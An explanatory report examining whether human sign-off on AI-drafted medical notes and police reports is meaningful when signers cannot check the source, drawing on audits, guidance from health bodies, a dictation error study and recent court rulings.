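# Human sign-off on AI summaries when the reviewer never saw the full source

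## How a recorded conversation becomes a signed AI summary

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then becomes their own record of the visit. Police departments use similar software to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. In social work, dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarise care assessments, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026). Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice* that the consequences there could be serious if nobody reviews the output properly. Suppliers also market such tools for summarising meetings, a use mentioned in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

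The *source* is the full conversation, or a recording or transcript of it. The *draft* is the AI-written summary before a person has approved it. *Sign-off* is the approval that makes the draft an official record, and it often comes with an *attestation*, a statement that the signer has reviewed the contents and that they are correct. Most signers took part in the conversation but remember only some of it, and many never go back to the recording. What their approval achieves depends on where errors enter and what the signer can check the draft against.

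### From the microphone to the file

The process begins with an audio recording, and later steps can't recover what the microphone misses, such as a nod, a wince or a word obscured by background noise. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, note that AI scribes may struggle with unspoken context. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, described police officers who had begun narrating events aloud because Draft One, a report-writing tool from the body-camera maker Axon, worked from audio alone. Errors can also arise before any software acts. If an interpreter leaves out part of a patient's answer, the scribe can carry the omission into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* traces such errors in simulated visits.

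Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which compares the transcript with a correct reference version:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. The formula weighs all words alike. In a conversation of 2,000 words, hearing "fifty" for "fifteen" adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate, as much as hearing "a" for "the". *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cautions that a low average rate can therefore hide serious errors in negations, tooth numbers and diagnoses. The software may also drop or mishear sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which often mean yes or no.

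The software must also work out who said what, a task called diarisation. A mistake here can change the meaning even when every word is transcribed correctly. If a daughter on speakerphone says she has stopped taking her tablets and the transcript attributes this to her father, the note may record that he has stopped taking his.

Next, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) drafts the summary from the transcript and sometimes the patient's existing record. While transcription aims to reproduce what people said, summarising requires choices about what matters, where it belongs and what to leave out. The model may omit something important, add something nobody said, or put a correct fact under the wrong heading. It may also make a tentative remark sound definite. Preston and colleagues, for example, raise the possibility that a plan the speakers only considered will appear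 as one they agreed. Because a single recording can produce a referral letter and a patient letter as well as a note, one mistake can end up in several documents.

The clinician can review the draft only after the conversation, so the check depends on memory, as Preston and colleagues point out. They expect particular trouble when the clinician has held several similar consultations or leaves the checking until later in the day. Review can remove errors from every earlier step, but it can also add one if the clinician misremembers and "corrects" a true statement.

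In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells organisations in the English health service to ensure that users review and approve the output before it goes any further. Until then the text is provisional, a status that Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, traces across official documents from many bodies. Under NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (IG stands for information governance), an organisation may delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed the summary as accurate and adequate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. In the model wording for patients in NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the clinician promises this deletion as soon as the notes have passed the check. Where an organisation works this way, deleting the recording and transcript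 after sign-off removes the best means of testing the summary.

A clinician who files the note by copying and pasting between systems can put it in the wrong patient's record. Once filed, the note goes to people who were never in the conversation, and they use it for referrals, letters, handovers, billing and legal disputes. Clinicians also copy parts of it into later notes, so one uncorrected error can spread across visits, as Elsayed (2026) explains in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*.

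### Four classes of error

Researchers who check drafts against sources often sort the errors into four classes, as in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) and *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

- An *omission* is something a speaker said that mattered and that is missing from the draft.
- A *fabrication* is something in the draft that the source does not support. Biro and colleagues use the somewhat broader label "addition", and many other researchers write "hallucination".
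- A *wrong detail* is a distorted version of something that does have a basis in the conversation, such as a wrong dose or the wrong relative in a family history. The audits call this "wrong output".
- *Misplaced text* is correct in itself but sits under the wrong heading or has no business in the record.

The classes take judgement to apply. Every summary leaves out most of the conversation, so what counts as an omission depends on what one thinks the record should contain. Fabrication can also be hard to delimit. When a draft presents a patient's description of a rash as a physical examination finding, the description has a basis in the source, but the claim that a clinician observed the rash does not. Fox and colleagues class this as an addition. They also found a case that did not fit their scheme, in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the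 note recorded the splint as applied.

### Who signs

The central case is a signer who took part in the conversation but has no practical access to the recording. The product may not play the audio back, the organisation may delete it early, or a clinician with a full list of patients may have no time to listen. The signer then has only the draft, the rest of the record, and their own memory of the conversation.

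Other participants could consult the recording or transcript, and the practical issue is whether they do. A police officer whose body camera captured the encounter is often in this position, and so is a clinician whose scribe keeps the transcript beside the draft.

A supervisor who was absent is worse placed than either to check the summary. A senior doctor may countersign a trainee's note, or a police sergeant may approve an officer's report, without having heard any of the conversation. Without the recording, the supervisor can check only whether the document is plausible and consistent with itself and with other records. Later readers face much the same limits. Preston and colleagues worry that AI drafting shifts checking onto these people, who are the least able to find out what the speakers said or meant.

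### An invented telephone consultation

In this invented case, Dr Amin, a general practitioner, telephones Mrs Cole, who is 61 and has type 2 diabetes. The call lasts 15 minutes. Mrs Cole takes 500 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. Her blood sugar is still too high, so Dr Amin doubles the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day. Mrs Cole then mentions a sore red patch on her left heel. She says the skin is not broken and nothing is oozing from it. Dr Amin tells her to come in if it gets worse. Near the end of the call, Mrs Cole mentions that penicillin gave her hives and a swollen lip on holiday last year. This reaction is not yet in her record.

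Dr Amin makes eight more calls and opens the draft two hours later. The screen shows the text without the audio, and the practice deletes recordings at sign-off. The draft reads smoothly and is right about most things, but it contains three errors.

| In the call | In the draft | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin raises metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day | "Metformin 500 mg twice daily" | Wrong detail |
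| Mrs Cole reports a reaction to penicillin | Nothing about allergies | Omission |
| Mrs Cole describes her heel, and nobody examines it | "On examination: left heel red, skin intact, no discharge" | Fabrication |

To catch the error, Dr Amin has to recognise that "500 mg" is wrong. This can be hard because 500 mg came up in the conversation and matches the old entry in the record. Dr Amin could catch it by clearly remembering the decision or, if the new prescription has already been issued, by noticing that its dose differs from the one in the note.

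The missing allergy is a different problem because nothing on the screen is wrong. To notice it, Dr Amin has to remember the remark unaided, which psychologists call free recall. Checking a displayed statement against memory is recognition. Biro and colleagues argue from this difference that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. The existing record won't help because it doesn't mention the reaction. A standing prompt to confirm allergies before signing might bring the remark back. If it doesn't, the only remaining evidence is the recording and Mrs Cole's own account.

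Dr Amin can catch the examination error without remembering Mrs Cole, because a doctor on a telephone call could not have looked at her heel. But Dr Amin still has to read the line closely enough to notice the error, and every descriptive word in it matches what Mrs Cole said. A supervisor who wasn't on the call could catch this error if the record marks the visit as a telephone call, and might catch the dose error by comparing the note with the prescription, but would have no way to catch the allergy error.

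Suppose Dr Amin signs the summary. A week later, Mrs Cole's heel is infected and a colleague sees her. The colleague finds no allergy on file, assumes the heel looked healthy to a doctor seven days earlier, and considers flucloxacillin, a penicillin.

In their audit, Fox and colleagues ran recorded and scripted consultations through commercial scribes and found real errors similar to each of these three. The scribes recorded a paracetamol regimen at half its strength, left out an allergy question that the patient had answered, and included examination findings in notes of telephone consultations.

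### Complacency, bias and forgetting

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, most definitions agree that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to competing demands on attention. Dr Amin would fit this description by skimming the draft while messages are waiting, reading the plan closely but skipping the examination section.

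*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, Dr Amin might remember saying 1,000 mg, see 500 mg and decide that the software must be right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the standard names for its two forms, "commission errors" and "omission errors". An omission error is a person's failure to act, while an omission in a draft is missing text. The missing text can lead to the failure, because a note without an allergy entry, for instance, gives the doctor no cue to add one.

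Complacency and bias are both failures to use evidence that the reviewer has or could get. A doctor who reads every line slowly but has forgotten the penicillin has a different problem. The missing fact is neither on the screen nor in the doctor's memory, so asking the doctor to take more care would achieve little. How often this happens depends on how much signers remember, which has to be tested by experiment.

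### Responsibility and verification

Taking responsibility for a record means agreeing to answer for it to a patient, an employer or a court. Verifying a record means comparing it with evidence of what happened. An attestation often covers both without distinguishing them, but a person can do either alone. Dr Amin takes responsibility for all three errors by pressing a button, while a clerk with the recording could find them without being responsible for any.

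Preston and colleagues draw the same distinction between formal responsibility and effective oversight. Institutions have mostly been clear about responsibility. Elsayed observes that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes, while vendors control how the software works and when it changes. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports a warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in AI-written case notes. This liability gives signers a reason to check a summary, but it doesn't give them any more source material to check it against.

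Even a correct draft can contain details that the reviewer cannot verify from memory. In the Oklahoma City case that Murphy and O'Brien reported, Sergeant Matt Gilmore used Draft One to write up a nearly hour-long search for suspects. The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing. Gilmore could answer for that sentence in court, but to verify it he would have had to play the audio or ask the other officer. By ticking the required box at the end of a report, officers disclosed only that they had used AI to produce it.

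## The view that the person who was there should sign

Regulators, health services and professional bodies mostly agree that the professional who took part in the conversation should approve the AI-drafted record. This view rests on established practice as well as argument, since doctors were signing documents typed by other people long before AI scribes existed. One study of that practice measured how many errors the review removed.

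### Presence, duty and availability

Someone who was there notices things that an audio recording doesn't capture. In *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), the Health Professional Councils Authority of New South Wales reminds doctors that scribes are "not seeing the patient". Scribes can also miss a hesitation or the subtleties of a long relationship between doctor and patient. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, adds hospital letters, test results and device readings to what a scribe can miss, since a doctor may look at these without mentioning them aloud.

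A sound recording would preserve some of this. If Mrs Cole pauses before saying that she takes her tablets, the pause is audible, though a transcript would probably lose it. But a recording can't capture what a doctor feels when pressing on an abdomen, and a recording of one visit can't show that this patient hardly ever complains. RACGP therefore expects GPs to add their own observations before they sign, so they contribute to the record as well as check it. The college also suggests that writing a note may help a doctor think a case through, and that nobody yet knows what is lost when software does the writing.

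The participant also has a professional duty to the patient that a typist or software company does not. "You, and only you, are responsible for your records," the Health Professional Councils Authority tells doctors. ACRRM (2025), the Australian college for rural doctors, holds them responsible for the record "no matter what the AI tool said". Atiku quotes a leaflet in which Royal Devon, an English health service, promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". NHS England warns that an NHS trust or primary care provider may also have to answer for a claim, because it cannot delegate its duty of care.

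If a patient later disputes the record, somebody has to explain it. *AI Scribes* (2023, revised 2025), from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), warns that a patient harmed by an error in an unreviewed entry may complain to the hospital or the regulator, or sue. A doctor who was present can describe the visit and give the reasons for a treatment, and a lawyer can test that account by questioning the doctor. Someone who had only listened to the recording could confirm the words but would often have to guess at the reasons.

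Participants are also the only reviewers available for every record. If five doctors each hold 25 ten-minute consultations in a day, a second person would need almost 21 hours to listen to them all. Many practices would have no recordings to review, because most scribe companies do not store the audio, according to RACGP.

Defenders of participant sign-off can argue that, of the people who could realistically read each note before it enters the record, the doctor who held the consultation knows the most about it. This can be true even if the doctor doesn't remember everything.

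### Signing what someone else typed

A doctor dictated a letter or report into a recorder, a typist typed it, and the doctor read and signed the result. Busy doctors sometimes skipped the reading and sent the letter out marked "dictated but not read". Critics objected that the mark passed the risk of a typing error to the recipient, who could not know what the doctor had said. It also did not free the doctor from responsibility for the letter. But it was candid, since readers could see that the doctor had not checked the text, whereas an ordinary signature on an unread letter suggests that the doctor had.

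In the United States, federal rules for hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, require "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service provided" to authenticate an entry. Under federal guidance for hospital inspectors, a system is unacceptable if doctors approve entries they cannot yet read, such as those nobody has typed, or if it treats a doctor's silence as approval. Neither the rules nor the guidance prescribes a method for checking an entry.

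American advice has also linked signing to fresh memory. In *The Importance of the Medical Record*, Ngo, Patel and colleagues (2016) tell providers to sign their notes and to document events as they happen, because memory for detail fades. They allow someone else to keep the record during a resuscitation, but say it then needs careful review "immediately after the event".

In one reported case, a doctor wrote the summaries of a patient's two hospital stays only after the patient had died during the second. The doctor put laboratory results from the second stay in the summary of the first, which made it look as if the doctor had been slow to act on them. Only a detailed review of both stays established the true order of events. The mistake happened even though the doctor had been responsible for the patient during both stays.

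Some American doctors later employed human scribes, who sit in on the visit and type the note. Hospitals have commonly asked the scribe to attest that they recorded the visit in the doctor's presence, and the doctor to attest that they performed the service and have reviewed the note for accuracy. In 2017 Medicare clarified that it requires only the treating clinician's signature, which it takes as affirming that the note adequately documents the care.

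Doctors Manitoba, which represents physicians in the Canadian province, applies the same principle to AI. The physician answers for the note's accuracy whether the physician, an AI scribe or a human assistant wrote the first draft. But the signer has less to check the note against when an AI scribe wrote it. A doctor who couldn't remember which knee hurt could ask a human scribe, who had also heard the patient.

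### What happened to errors in dictated notes

The best historical evidence that review removes errors comes from dictation with speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American health care organisations. Software converted each dictation to text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

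To find the errors, the researchers made their own transcript of each dictation, playing the audio repeatedly and at different speeds. They compared all three versions of the note with this transcript. Two doctors then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that an error could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
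|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The number of clinically significant errors fell by more than 95% between the raw text and the signed note. Transcriptionists reduced it from 468 to 41, and the doctors then roughly halved what was left. These are net figures, since an edit can introduce an error as well as remove one.

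How the two reviewers divided the work matters because the overall result is now cited as evidence about AI scribes. In a passage on clinicians' review of AI drafts, O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors "from 63.6% to 7.8%". Those figures match the ones in the table, which are percentages of notes containing such an error and reflect both reviewers' work. The doctors' review accounted for the drop from 14.7% to 7.8%.

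That step still counts in favour of participant sign-off. The transcriptionists had already removed the easier mistakes, and the doctors often came back to the text late, signing a median of over 23 hours and a mean of more than four days after a note was returned. The doctors also added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37, which fits the argument that participants know things the typed text lacks. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether these changes made the notes more accurate.

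Other findings suggest that some doctors signed with little or no reading. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had dictated "groin mass".

The study's results apply only partly to AI scribes. The dictating doctor had already decided what the note should contain, whereas an AI scribe makes that selection and the doctor has to notice what it left out. The researchers also measured errors against the dictation, not the visit, so a note could count as free of errors even if the doctor forgot to dictate a penicillin allergy.

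The process also no longer includes a transcriptionist, who worked from the audio and left blanks to show the doctor where the text was in doubt. A doctor with an AI scribe usually has to do that job as well, often without the recording. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that moving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they could not review their notes adequately.

Finally, many speech-recognition errors were easy to spot. A reader may well notice that "cereal high resolution anoscopy" should say "serial". Errors are harder to spot when the sentence still reads fluently. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, for use every four hours as needed. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", but the instruction still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the signing doctor caught the error. A language model writes fluent sentences, so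 its errors are more likely to be of this second kind.

Even with training and a reference transcript, each of the study's two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors the other found in a subset of 33 notes. Most of the missed errors were minor.

### What current guidance asks of signers

Guidance on AI scribes is recent and changes quickly. NHS England first issued its advice for adopting organisations in April 2025 and has since revised it. Digital Health reported in *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) that separate guidance on data protection and patient rights came out in April 2026. NHS England last edited the part for professionals in May.

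Ahpra, Australia's national regulator of health practitioners, covers scribes briefly in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) gives a fuller account. CPSO, the medical regulator in Ontario, Canada, sets out its position in *Advice to the Profession*, last updated in August 2025.

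| Body | When to check | What to check for |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Every time, before the text enters the record and soon enough for "a meaningful review" | Inaccuracies, and details about other people that don't belong in the record |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Ideally at the end of the visit | Hallucinations, over-summarising, missing information, bias |
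| RACGP | As soon as possible after the visit | False positives and negatives, missing information |
| Health Professional Councils Authority | Every time | Accuracy, completeness, hallucinations |
| Ahpra | No time given | Accuracy and relevance |
| CPSO | No time given | Accuracy, completeness, bias |
| CMPA | Before errors become part of the record | Hallucinations, misinterpretation, bias |

All seven make the clinician responsible, and most call for a prompt check. They differ more on what the clinician should look for. The Australian Commission's list is the most useful because it names missing information and over-summarising, which are easy to overlook in a well-written note. "Accuracy and completeness" describes a good record but doesn't help the clinician tell whether a note is accurate and complete.

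None of the seven tells the signer to compare the draft with the recording, and none sets a minimum time for the check. Atiku found a similar gap across 74 official documents. The Health Professional Councils Authority comes closest to saying what the draft should be compared with when it tells doctors to ask themselves, "Does this accurately reflect the consultation that occurred?" Without the audio, the answer rests largely on the doctor's memory. The Authority also tells doctors to "review the transcript", but it appears to mean the scribe's output in general. NHS England asks organisations choosing a product to find out whether users can review the transcript, but it doesn't require the signer to do so.

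NHS England makes one exception, for consultations that a scribe has translated from another language. It says that someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation, so it accepts that a professional can be present throughout and still be unable to verify the draft. It does not apply the same reasoning to a professional who understood every word but has since forgotten some of them.

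Like NHS England, some Canadian bodies favour keeping only the summary. The CMPA reports that Quebec's medical college regards recordings and verbatim transcripts as drafting aids, which doctors should destroy once the note is final. A legal summary on Mondaq lists "summary-only records" among the expectations of new guidelines in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta. It also describes human review as coming "before or soon after entry" into the medical record. If review comes after entry, colleagues may read an unchecked draft first. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues noted that some dictated notes stayed unsigned for weeks or months while other users could already see them.

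Ontario has gone furthest in considering how to prove a review took place. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that doctors had guidelines for checking notes but did not have to attest in the software that they had done so. It recommended that suppliers build in a control to enforce this. Ontario's privacy commissioner, in guidance that Atiku quotes, wants systems to flag text that has "not yet been reviewed" and to block its disclosure until someone has verified it.

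These controls would usefully stop a draft from being used without approval, but they would not show how carefully anyone had read it. For example, doctors had signed all sixteen of the dictated notes that still contained the transcriptionists' question marks.

Guidance is just as unsettled on how much effort the check should take. The Health Professional Councils Authority tells doctors to consider how long it will take and to adjust their working day if necessary. Doctors Manitoba urges its members to "take a sec to double check". A few seconds might be enough to spot a wrong name, but they are hardly enough to think back over a 15-minute conversation and ask what is missing.

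The expectation that a clinician will review the output also affects how regulators treat the software. RACGP explains that scribes used in Australian general practice fall outside medical device regulation because they have no therapeutic use and "simply summarise information", which GPs must then independently review. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care cautions that newer features, such as suggesting a diagnosis nobody mentioned, may bring a product within the rules. NHS England, by contrast, considers a tool that uses generative AI to summarise probably a medical device. It says the same may be true of any product with functions that make its output harder for the user to verify, but is unlikely to be true of a tool that only produces transcripts, which a qualified user can easily verify.

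## The view that the signature certifies what the signer cannot know

Critics of sign-off agree that someone should answer for an AI-written record. Their objection is that a signature promises readers more than the signer was in a position to find out. The argument runs as follows:

1. By signing, a person states that the record is accurate, and often that it is complete.
2. The signer can compare the draft only with their own memory of the conversation.
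3. That memory does not hold many of the details in the draft, or many of those missing from it.
4. A signature gives readers better grounds for believing a detail only if the signer had some way to tell whether it was right.
5. For the details that memory does not hold, the signature therefore moves the blame for an error onto the signer without adding knowledge.

Anyone can check premise 1 by reading attestations, whose wording varies. Premise 4 is a point of logic. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and later sections test them. Premise 2 depends on what the product and the employer let signers see, and on whether signers open the recording when they have one. Premise 3 depends on how well people remember conversations.

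The conclusion applies only to details the signer can't judge. The doctors in the dictation study removed errors before signing, so their signatures added knowledge overall. But a signature covers the whole document, and a reader can't tell which sentences the signer remembered and which merely looked plausible. Dr Amin remembered the heel, but that is little help to a colleague who needs to know about allergies to decide whether to prescribe a penicillin.

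### The drafting fiction

In a study published in October 2026, Atiku examined how official bodies describe this approval in 74 documents. Only 13 dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-generated clinical notes, while the rest covered neighbouring subjects such as medical devices, privacy and procurement. He identified a convention he calls the "drafting fiction", in which institutions treat AI-generated text as provisional until a clinician approves it and as a professional record afterwards. "Fiction" here has roughly its legal sense, as when courts treat a company as a person to settle who owes what to whom, and does not imply deceit.

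The same approval serves different purposes in different documents. North East London NHS uses it to reassure patients, telling them in a leaflet that the scribe "does not add anything directly" to their record. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health treats it as a professional responsibility and says the clinician must confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", which is premise 1 in its strongest form.

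The documents contain much less about how a clinician could know this. Atiku found that they do not specify whether to compare the summary with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's confirmation. Yet some of the errors they warn about are very small. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, mentions "does" turning into "does not". A testing report from south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product it covered, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned where a product tends to go wrong may therefore have to relearn this after an update.

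Atiku alone judged which passages counted, although he published the supporting extracts and discarded 344 of his 714 initial classifications on rereading. He also left out professional membership bodies, such as the British Medical Association, which may give more practical advice. The study examined official guidance, so it can't show how clinicians review their notes. Atiku doesn't go as far as the critics. He thinks relying on the clinician may be reasonable if organisations define the check and protect time for it. If they don't, he argues, the draft label may do more to make clinicians answer for errors the software helped to create than to control the software.

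### Blame and control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this kind of transfer as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

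The idea only partly fits sign-off. A pilot may have seconds to understand what an autopilot has done, while a doctor or police officer can usually rewrite any part of a draft or discard it. These signers control the text, but they may lack the information they need to use that control well. Elish's term therefore suits Dr Amin's missing penicillin allergy better than it suits a note that a doctor signs unread, because the doctor who didn't read the note could have done more.

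Defenders of sign-off reply that accountability deters carelessness even when checking is imperfect. Someone who expects to answer for a record has a reason to read it closely while the conversation is fresh. Liability can also change how clinicians speak during the conversation itself. Atiku quotes an observation that some practitioners speak "slower and clearer" so that the scribe captures what they say. A doctor worried about omissions might likewise repeat an allergy aloud.

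This reply has merit, especially for errors that the signer could find with more effort or that better preparation would prevent. But a penalty cannot make signers remember a remark they have forgotten, and a penalty that falls on the signer alone puts little pressure on the supplier.

### How Draft One produces a police report

Premise 2 looks weaker in policing because the officer's body camera has recorded the event and the department normally keeps the recording. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, Axon's system uploads and transcribes the audio, and the officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. The officer can also add details by speaking or typing.

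Draft One then writes a narrative, by default in the first person. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, it leaves a bracketed "[INSERT]" for the officer to fill in. The first person presents every detail as the officer's own account. In Sergeant Gilmore's report, those details included a car's colour, which he did not remember anyone mentioning.

Axon's default settings block its AI tool for drafting police reports from being used for felonies and arrests, but departments can lift these limits. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) quotes Axon executives as saying that most departments then using the tool applied it to all incidents.

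Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as a line about an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and the officer has to remove them before submitting the report. The other requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Both can show that somebody worked on the text, but an officer can delete an absurd sentence without remembering the incident, and moving words around counts towards the required changes. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the planted errors.

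Before submitting the report or copying it into another system, the officer types their name under an acknowledgement. In Axon's standard wording, which departments can change, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, that they believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon's audit trail records this step as "Signed for a Draft One liability disclosure".

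This acknowledgement is more modest than "true, accurate, and complete". An officer with a mistaken memory could honestly sign the part about recollection. But the officer also promises to testify to the report's accuracy, which restores the stronger claim. The officer has also read the draft by the time of signing, so the memory used to check it may already include details taken from it. Experiments on memory distortion are relevant to how often that happens.

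However, officers don't have to rely on memory. The recording and its transcript are available beside the draft, so premise 2 is false of the product when a department allows full access, though it may still be true of what officers do. When a department creates a new user role, Axon's default bars people in that role from playing the recording, but they can still read the transcript and generate drafts. An officer with only the transcript could find something that the language model invented or left out. Comparing the draft with the transcript would not reveal a word that the speech recognition misheard, because the draft was generated from that transcript.

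Time also limits how thoroughly an officer can check a draft. In a Pima County, Arizona, demonstration covered by Fox News, a deputy used Draft One to finish a report in five minutes instead of 30. A captain there said that deputies can verify the draft's completeness and accuracy. They can, but five minutes is not enough to replay a half-hour encounter. However, a randomised trial that Stanley cites found that officers in one department wrote reports no faster with the tool, and police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using it in 2024 because it saved them no time, according to Techdirt.

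### Prosecutors and courts respond

On 25 September 2024, the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. In the memo, which GeekWire obtained, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel J. Clark said he expected many officers to approve drafts containing errors they had not noticed. His example was an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He argued that an officer reviewing a lot of material on a deadline could easily miss that.

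In Clark's scenario, the officer would certify the report under penalty of perjury and later testify that it is accurate, and the defence would then prove it wrong. The officer would blame the AI but could not show that the software made the mistake, or that it was "an error of oversight, and not falsehood", because Axon kept no copy of the original draft at that time. (California's SB 524 has since required police there to keep it.) Prosecutors may also have to disclose the false statement to defendants in the officer's later cases, because *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to give the defence evidence in its favour.

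Axon replied that officers remain responsible for their reports and that a human officer must edit, review and approve each one. Its main safeguard was therefore the step that Clark expected to fail. Clark gave one example and no error rate, and an officer writing unaided might also put a colleague in the wrong place. His point about proof is stronger because it holds however rare the errors are. An officer who makes an honest mistake in an unaided report can at least explain where it came from. In spring 2025, a spokesperson for the office repeated its position in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, saying that a human needed to write every report.

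The best-known error came from Heber City, Utah. In January 2026, Sergeant Rick Keel told a local television station that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, and produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. The station attributed the draft to Draft One, which the department was testing alongside a rival product. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that recounts the episode, argues that this is the safest kind of error because no one would approve it. Its author worries more about a report in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. An officer can reject the frog from general knowledge, but needs a clear memory or the video to choose between "into" and "toward". Heber City kept using AI and added more review, which is a reasonable remedy for absurd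 errors but is less certain to catch a wrong preposition.

Courts have begun to question whether they can rely on the officer's assurance. In Arizona, a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving on 29 October 2026 and used Truleo, another AI tool, to help write the report. The report ended with a statement that all facts came "solely" from the officer's account, according to Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026). Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the man. Fenzel said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written some or all of the allegations, and so could not determine probable cause, the grounds needed to hold a suspect. He left prosecutors free to continue the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

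A lawyer for the state police replied that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body-camera footage before submitting it. That policy would meet the critics' main objection if troopers follow it, since the footage would take the place of memory. But the disclosure contained only an assurance to the court that the facts were the trooper's, with no account of how the trooper had checked them or whether the trooper had watched the footage.

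State police policy also requires a supervisor to review the report. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, who averaged 22 years' experience approving reports, read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. They did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones. This suggests that a supervisor can't rely on a report's style to know when it needs a closer look, though it doesn't show that the officers would have missed factual errors.

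Fenzel's second case involved Draft One itself. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's report included Axon's acknowledgement. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge because the narrative lacked facts that the charge required. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the report contained little information about how much the AI had contributed. These are early rulings by one commissioner, and they concern who wrote the report more than whether it was accurate. Still, in both cases the officer's assurance did not give the court the information it wanted.

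Prosecutors have responded in different ways. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) called the tools "currently unsuited" to criminal investigations. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use the tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). The Maricopa County Attorney's Office accepts AI assistance but wants officers to disclose it. On 10 November it emailed police agencies about how to word the disclosure, and Grigg (2026) made the email public in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The office admitted that it did not know exactly what judges expected, but it offered a template in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

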